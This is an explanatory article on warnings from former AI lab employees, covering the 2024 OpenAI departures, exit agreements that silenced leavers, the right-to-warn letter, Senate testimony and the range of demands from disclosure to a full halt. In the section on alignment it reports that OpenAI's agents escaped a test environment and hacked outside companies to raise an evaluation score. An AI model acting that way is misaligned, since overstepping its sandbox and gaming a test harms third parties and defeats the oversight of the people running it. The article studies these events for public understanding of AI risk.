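# Former AI lab employees' public warnings, and why few of them call for a full halt

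## Who the insiders are and what they can ask for

Since 2023, insiders (current or former employees of the companies building the most capable AI systems) have warned the public that this work could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. Some resigned before speaking out, while others kept their jobs. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and Jacob Coxon, whose post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement in that period. Most insiders have asked for more disclosure, outside checks or ways of slowing down, and few have asked the companies to stop altogether. This is puzzling at first, because someone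 who thinks a project might kill everyone would seem to have every reason to want it stopped.

### What the labs build

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The expensive part is pre-training, when tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months so the model can learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The lab can then release the model to the public or use it only inside the company. A demand to "stop" could therefore mean an end to training new models,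 releasing them, or using them in-house.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Many leading companies openly aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because a model's behaviour comes from training, not from code written line by line, and developers discover that behaviour largely through testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum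 grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI could respond by pausing its own model training. The worry about superintelligence is that a similar failure in a far more capable system might leave nobody able to respond.

In automated AI research, also known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that full automation had not arrived, but that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. They also described a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. People still chose which problems to work on. If AI took over that part too, the pace of progress would depend mainly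 on computing power, and Favaro and Clark thought small misalignments might compound from one generation of models to the next until humans lost control.

### Why employees' warnings carry weight, and what holds them back

Employees see models before release and watch the company decide what to do with them. Bengio and colleagues found that the public and policymakers, by contrast, know little about how labs develop and safeguard their most advanced models, and least of all about systems that stay inside the company. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI, wrote that when a lab takes a serious risk, its own staff "will be the first to know". As an example of what only an insider could report, they alleged that OpenAI had deployed its GPT-4 model in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures.

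Insiders have the most authority on questions such as whether a lab followed its procedures, which they can answer as witnesses. When they judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, they are mostly reasoning from arguments that outsiders can assess too, although insiders see earlier how fast the models are improving. A warning often includes both kinds of claim.

Insiders have legal and financial reasons to stay quiet. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) objected to broad confidentiality agreements that let insiders raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. It argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal activity, and no regulation yet covered many of the risks at issue. Lab employees also often hold vested equity, meaning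 company shares or share-like units they have already earned. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had demanded that departing staff give up the right ever to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars.

Loyalty is harder to measure, but the same letter shows it. Saunders and Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They still closed by hoping that, with appropriate regulation, the company "may yet live up to its mission statement", a hope that people who want a company shut down do not usually express.

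### Six steps from free speech to a full halt

What insiders ask for ranges from very mild to drastic. In order of how much each demand would interfere with development:

1. Freedom to speak, and disclosure. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Hilton and colleagues, called on AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff take such concerns to boards, regulators and the public. Labs could grant all of this and go on building exactly as before.

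2. Binding oversight, meaning outside checks with the force of law. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed California's bill SB 1047 in September 2024, as Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The bill would have obliged developers to publish a safety and security protocol, and it included whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A later bill that became law, SB 53, codified safety commitments the labs had made voluntarily, according to the California Senate.

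3. Building the means to slow down, without slowing down yet. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that the signers were asking for preparation and not for any change of speed now.

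4. A slowdown or a conditional pause. A slowdown is a deliberate, coordinated reduction in the speed of frontier development. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop if other developers stop too, or if a stated danger sign appears. Anthropic took a position of this kind in June 2026, when Favaro and Clark wrote that the company expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The catch, which they acknowledged, is that the systems for verifying this do not exist yet.

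5. A prohibition on superintelligence: a legal ban that stays until stated conditions are met, while weaker AI remains allowed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for such a ban with two conditions for lifting it, broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

6. A full halt: stopping the development of all more capable frontier models now, with no end date. The clearest example comes from outside the labs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in TIME in March 2023 for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and wanted it to come down over the years as training methods became more efficient.

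This ranks what people ask for, not how worried they are. Someone can think extinction likely and still ask only for whistleblower protection, perhaps because it seems winnable. Joint letters widen the gap between what people fear and what they ask for, since organisers look for wording that many people can sign. Mowshowitz collected comments from two OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Dean Ball did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, while Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A signature on a joint letter is therefore good evidence that a person supports what the letter asks for, but it doesn't reliably show whether they want more.

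### Telling a pause, a prohibition and a halt apart

Press reports often confuse these demands. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools, but CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that its signers had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described the request as one for tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had described Anthropic as advocating a pause, "but only if" labs in several countries agreed to stop as well. That description keeps the condition but makes a statement about what the company would do sound like a campaign.

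News outlets also relabelled the 2025 call for a prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a "ban", which is fair enough, while Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* called it both a "halt" and a "moratorium". One signatory explained in Asia Times that the statement was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023".

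Headlines explain some of this, because "ban" is shorter than a list of conditions. Timing explains some of it too. On the day "Pacing the Frontier" came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development, and CNN covered both in one article. The campaigners' own vocabulary also contributes. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute used "moratorium" for a government-imposed stop of six months or more, and Yudkowsky used it the same month for an indefinite one.

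Four questions sort the demands out better than their names do: what must stop, when, for whom, and until when.

| Text | What must stop | When | For whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | All AI labs | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs | Immediately | Every country, including governments and militaries | No end date |
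| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Immediately | Everyone (no exceptions named) | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, slowed or paused | Once others verifiably do the same | Labs at or near the frontier, in several countries | Temporary, end point left open |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | n/a | n/a | n/a |

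Unlike a full halt, a prohibition on superintelligence would let a lab train its next model, provided that model fell short of superintelligence. In practice, this difference depends on whether anyone can tell where the line is. Yudkowsky thought a lab might cross critical thresholds without noticing. If he is right, a regulator would have to stop training well below superintelligence to enforce the ban, which brings a prohibition closer to a halt. A conditional pause has the opposite weakness, because it never stops anything if its conditions are never met.

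### Two texts of 2023

The pause letter in the table is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and it has gathered 31,810 signatures. It argued that labs were in an out-of-control race to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point was now.

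Few insiders signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers among the early signatories. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered two other objections, saying that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean training runs above some threshold of computing power, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little".

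The letter belongs at step 4 because it called for a temporary pause, which no lab adopted. One sentence in it fits further up the scale, saying that powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident" of positive effects and manageable risks. Taken as a rule, that would keep the pause in place until somebody had demonstrated safety, which is close to the logic of the 2025 prohibition. But the letter also said that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and the institute's FAQ limited the demand to a "very small pool of actors".

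Two months later, the heads of the leading labs, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior researchers also signed, among them Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. TIME described the statement as the AI chiefs' most unified yet on existential risk.

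The statement has no place on the scale because its signers endorsed a view of the danger but asked for no particular measure on training, release or regulation. That probably helps explain why the people running the labs could sign. After the statement appeared in May 2023, an engineer who talked about extinction was repeating something the chief executive had endorsed in public, and could ask why the company's conduct did not match. Saunders and Kokotajlo did much the same in 2024 when they argued for SB 1047 against OpenAI's opposition and quoted Altman's own remark that the worst case for AI could be "lights out for all of us".

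## The departures from OpenAI in 2024 and the agreements that kept leavers silent

Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk as OpenAI's chief scientist. Within a year he had left the company, as had several colleagues who worked on controlling very capable AI, and more people left during the rest of 2024. Few of the early leavers explained why they left. One likely reason for their silence was OpenAI's exit agreements, whose terms became public in May 2024.

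### The superalignment team and its missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far smarter than people. Developers steered models largely by having people judge their outputs, but people cannot reliably judge work that is too advanced for them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined the team, later said its goal was to find a successor to that method. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a rough analogy for humans supervising a superintelligence.

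OpenAI publicly promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team who said it never got close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let teams request more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

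The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. Tech Brew reported in 2026 that a New Yorker investigation had put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share would have been consistent with the first year of the last schedule, but OpenAI disbanded the team before its first anniversary. Aschenbrenner said the pledge had been a key part of recruiting people to the team.

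Conflict among OpenAI's leaders weakened the team further. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his role, and Altman was reinstated within five days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, which left the team without anyone senior enough to secure computing power for it. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the crisis, while one said it had existed from the start. If that source is right, the shortage did not begin as a reprisal for Sutskever's vote, but the original promise of computing power looks emptier.

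### February to May 2024

William Saunders, a superalignment researcher, resigned on 15 February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans.

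OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner the same spring. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview, cautioning that it was only his side of the story. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and technical secrets from spies, especially China's. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for leaking, because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the confidential parts first, and that the company told him the security memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned.

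Sutskever announced his exit on Tuesday 14 May, the day after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-4o model. Leike's first message was just "I resigned". That Friday he explained himself in a series of posts, which Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns* (2024). He wrote that safety culture and processes "have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

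Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI also said it was moving the superalignment researchers into its wider research arm so that they would no longer work separately. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that explanation seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well have more influence on it. But they also lose a leader whose whole job is to argue for them, and by Kahn's account the team had lacked one since November.

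### What a leaver had to sign

On the day Leike explained his resignation, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed why so few of his former colleagues were talking. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, described the exit agreement, and five days later Vox published the documents behind it. The process worked like this:

1. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Because the company was private, they could turn that equity into money only at occasional share sales that OpenAI organised, known as tender offers.
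2. When people left, OpenAI wrote to them that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them.
3. The exit papers included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. In return the leaver received nothing new, only the equity they had already earned.
4. In practice the deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when the leavers asked for more time to find a lawyer.
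5. A leaver who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. One man who refused and hired a lawyer got a different warning, that OpenAI would shut him out of future tender offers. He would still own his units but would have no way of selling them.

OpenAI's power to do this came from the founding documents of the holding company that managed its equity. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and decide who could take part in a tender offer.

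Companies often offer departing staff extra money for signing an agreement. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which staff had already earned, if they didn't sign. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this threat was "egregious and unusual".

The agreement forbade anyone who signed it from acknowledging that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content or bound by contract, and new recruits had little chance of hearing about the terms before they joined. When Kahn investigated the superalignment team, the sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both.

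### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo did not sign. That June, he wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up later was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision, and he left expecting to lose his equity after 60 days.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up was probably 85% or more of his family's net worth. He confirmed to an online commenter that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. The encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity at about $2 million. He said at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. Refusing to sign did not free him to say everything, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

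Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, as he confirmed in May 2024 after OpenAI backed down. His refusal to sign is still good evidence of how seriously he took the matter, because he expected to lose the equity by refusing. Aschenbrenner also turned down the exit papers. OpenAI had fired him shortly before his first equity was due to vest, and it offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed. Unlike Kokotajlo, he was not risking equity he had already earned.

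### What OpenAI changed, and who had known

The day after Piper's first story, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. On 22 May, after Vox had obtained the documents, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. It also wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed.

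Vox pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let critics sell their equity. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. On 1 July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to a letter of 8 August from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards Congress had created for people who report violations. On 31 July OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff concerns that it had opened in March. In her letter,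 Warren asked which document would apply if the new employee handbook and an old contract conflicted.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI's leadership knew about the threat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Altman had signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, but he could have done so without reading every clause, so his signature alone doesn't prove that he lied. In a declaration attached to a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his judgement of Altman's character should be treated with some caution.

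### The count of August 2024

The best-known figure for the scale of the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff were left, a loss of nearly half within several months. These staff worked on ways to keep a future, very capable system from causing a catastrophe. Those who left included OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Markov, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and several others.

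The number is Kokotajlo's estimate, given four months after he had left, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. OpenAI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor contradicted it, but said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The count excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products, and Kokotajlo said that some former superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

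He said the departures had not been coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

### Complaints about one company

Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time", and in his last months there his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He wanted OpenAI itself to rank safety higher. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who made her resignation public on 22 May, said she shared Leike's concerns and had others, according to Gizmodo.

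Aschenbrenner's complaints were also about how OpenAI was run. He wanted better protection against espionage, and he thought the company had a pattern of breaking its commitments. During the November crisis, he had refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign. He agreed that the board should go, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI expecting it to invest much more in safety research as its models improved, but he wrote that "OpenAI never made this pivot". In 2023 he urged Altman to make it. He said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He also argued that nobody understands neural networks well enough to know whether they will stay aligned with human interests as they get smarter, so the results could be "catastrophic in the long term". In the same statement he wrote that these systems could do enormous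 good. As a remedy, he proposed in June 2024 that all the labs be more transparent, and he and other signers set out this proposal in the right-to-warn letter.

By August Kokotajlo and Saunders were also asking for regulation, in their letter backing California's SB 1047. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* quoted their complaint about Altman that now "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan as of 2022. Under that plan, the labs would assess long-term risks and voluntarily commit to particular responses if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, which would give legislators a template. Kokotajlo had believed in this plan, and he was objecting that OpenAI had abandoned the route to regulation, not yet calling for a halt.

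### Complaints about the whole race

The people who left late in the year said less about Altman and more about the situation all the labs were in. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives several reasons, including the limits on what he could publish and a wish to be less biased. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits on publishing, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. Kokotajlo had put it more harshly, describing a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks. Fortune (2024) reported that, before the November crisis, Altman had berated board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

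Brundage wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the rest of the world. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, and thought the answer depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He also said that in most cases people should take a job at OpenAI, since careful staff improve its culture.

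He wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years, too soon to build entirely new institutions, so he looked first to powers that governments already had. He also said good intentions at one lab would not be enough, because each company assumes its rivals will cut corners and has no way to check, so it is tempted to do the same. He therefore favoured research into how a company could prove its systems were safe without revealing its secrets, and international cooperation instead of a race between democracies and autocracies.

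Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI readiness team when he left and moved its members to other teams. Two people who had worked with him soon followed. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher, resigned in November. In a message to colleagues, published in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he wrote that he had many unanswered questions about the past twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He thought OpenAI was on course to make AGI but found it increasingly hard to help make AGI go well. According to Data Center Dynamics, he also wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He asked his colleagues to act with integrity and to think clearly about whether their decisions served the mission, but he did not ask for any law or policy.

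Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy with Brundage, told colleagues that with him gone and the team dissolved, she could no longer see a place for her work at OpenAI. The company's changes over the previous year had also unsettled her. She asked those who stayed to remember that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and gently warned them that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected within the decade.

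Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, was much blunter. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure on 27 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quoted him as saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time". Like Brundage, he thought even a responsible lab would feel pressure to speed up as long as others could cut corners.

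Adler then said he hoped labs would be "candid about real safety regs needed to stop this". In context, "this" is the pressure on every lab to speed up, so he was asking for rules that would end the race and for the labs to admit they needed them. Given what he said about speed, he may also have wanted a deliberate slowdown, but he did not call for one in that statement.

### Leaving without a warning

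Sutskever is the most striking of those who left quietly. He had voted to fire Altman and had led the team that never received its promised computing power, yet his farewell message said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Fortune (2024) took the message to suggest that he was leaving for a personally meaningful project, not over safety. Eight months later, Nolan noted that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

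Many senior people outside the superalignment team also left that year. Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research vice president, left in September, and Lilian Weng, the vice president for research and safety, announced her resignation in November. Transformer listed all four without reporting a safety complaint from any of them. Weng and Schulman later joined Thinking Machines Lab, the AI start-up that Murati founded. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August, spoke out, but his complaint was about copyright.

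Silence from before late May 2024 is weak evidence of what a former employee thought. Saunders said "no comment" in February but signed the right-to-warn letter in June. The agreement doesn't explain every quiet exit, however. Cullen O'Keefe, who left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, said he had no non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler resigned after the company had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers, so the clause is unlikely to explain why their requests were modest. They may have had other financial or professional reasons for restraint.

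## The right-to-warn letter and what came of it

On 4 June 2024, thirteen insiders, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, about two weeks after OpenAI dropped its demand that departing employees never criticise it. Legislators later took up part of what the group asked for, in a form that helps some employees a good deal and others hardly at all.

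### The argument

The signers first said they believed in "the potential of AI technology to deliver unprecedented benefits to humanity". They then listed risks including deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and the loss of control of autonomous AI systems, which could end in human extinction. They spent little time defending this list because, they said, AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged the dangers. They hoped that guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public could control the risks.

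The signers doubted that AI companies would submit to such guidance, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change that. They named no company, but the failed attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to remove Altman was a recent example of such a structure falling short.

The companies also knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely different harms were. They had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signers did not trust all of them to volunteer it. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements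 silenced these employees, whistleblower law did not protect warnings about risks that were still legal, and some signers feared retaliation.

On this argument, employees matter so much because there are no regulators. The signers could have asked for some, but they addressed the companies instead, which is slightly odd, since they had just explained why the companies would resist scrutiny. But OpenAI had backed down over its exit agreements within days of bad publicity, so a public appeal was reasonable to try, and it didn't need a vote in Congress.

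### The four principles

The signers called on companies to commit to four principles:

1. No ban on criticism. A company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "hindering" covers more than confiscation. It would also rule out OpenAI's threat to shut a leaver out of share sales.
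2. An anonymous channel. Current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. The anonymity would have to be verifiable, so that staff need not take the company's word for it.
3. A culture of open criticism. Employees could also raise concerns about the company's technology in public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
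4. Public disclosure as a last resort. A company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last of these is the most demanding for a company, because it would excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signers softened it by accepting that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one exists, but they held that until then employees should remain free to go to the public. A company that dislikes leaks therefore has a reason to build a good channel.

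None of the four principles mentions how large a model a company may train, how fast it may work or what it may release.

### Who signed

Press counts of the signers differ. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) spoke of "more than a dozen" people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while The Hill added Anthropic to their employers. The signature list settles it:

| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
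|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Anthropic was probably counted because Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, listed it as a former employer. He was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. The former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler, Kokotajlo and Saunders. Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee, also signed by name.

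All four signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names. That is consistent with the fear of retaliation they described, but signing anonymously also carries less risk, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels. Three prominent outsiders, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, endorsed the letter. Bengio and Russell had advised on the 2023 pause letter, so people who wanted much more than a right to speak also backed this one.

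### The complaint that it revealed nothing

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected the same day that the group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. That description is accurate. The letter names no company, model or incident, doesn't say whether any lab had come close to a disaster, and gives far more space to contracts, reporting channels and retaliation than to the dangers themselves.

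The signers said in the letter that the agreements they objected to stopped them from giving details. This explanation is only partly convincing for those who had left OpenAI. The company had by then dropped the non-disparagement clause, so they could criticise it in general terms. But their confidentiality obligations remained, and a specific account of a security lapse or a skipped test might well have breached them.

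Saunders saw the letter as a way to make later disclosures possible, and he explained this more plainly when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that seeing OpenAI's exit agreement had "really opened my eyes" to the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), to which he attached the letter, he told the senators that if they wanted to hear from insiders, they had to make it "safe and easy".

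He then made one himself, testifying that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, told the same hearing that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 early to tens of thousands of users in India, without approval from an internal safety board meant to coordinate the two companies. Saunders and Kokotajlo had blamed OpenAI for that launch.

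Both witnesses gave these facts under oath, and they are the kind of facts the critics had wanted, but they concern security and procedure. Neither witness described a lab hiding a system that was already out of control, so it seems unlikely that the signers were withholding something that serious.

### What the former insiders asked the Senate for

The hearing, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", took place on 17 September 2024. Hendrix (2024) published the exchanges in *Transcript*. Besides Saunders and Toner, the senators heard from Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

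Saunders was the most alarmed. He thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years. When the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, invited predictions, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. Yet he asked for oversight: third-party testing before and after release, with shared results; an independent oversight body; compulsory transparency; and protection for whistleblowers. He wanted further requirements to begin only once testing showed that a system had become dangerously capable. He argued that companies that knew those requirements in advance would be less likely to reach the last minute with billions of dollars invested and safety questions unresolved. He also believed that "we can figure out how to make this technology safe".

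Toner's requests were milder still. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she listed transparency requirements, research on measuring AI and its risks, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability for harm. She told the senators these steps would "in no way impede further innovation". In the same hearing, she said people at several companies had told her, in effect, "please help us slow down".

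Those two remarks are hard to reconcile, because measures that impede nothing will not slow anyone down. Toner explained that she did not know how soon smarter-than-human AI would come or how hard it would be to control. She therefore favoured steps that would be useful either way, and wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could phase in quickly or slowly. This approach is sensible if there is time to see the danger coming, but it helps less if Saunders's three-year estimate is right and Congress takes two of those years to pass the first bill.

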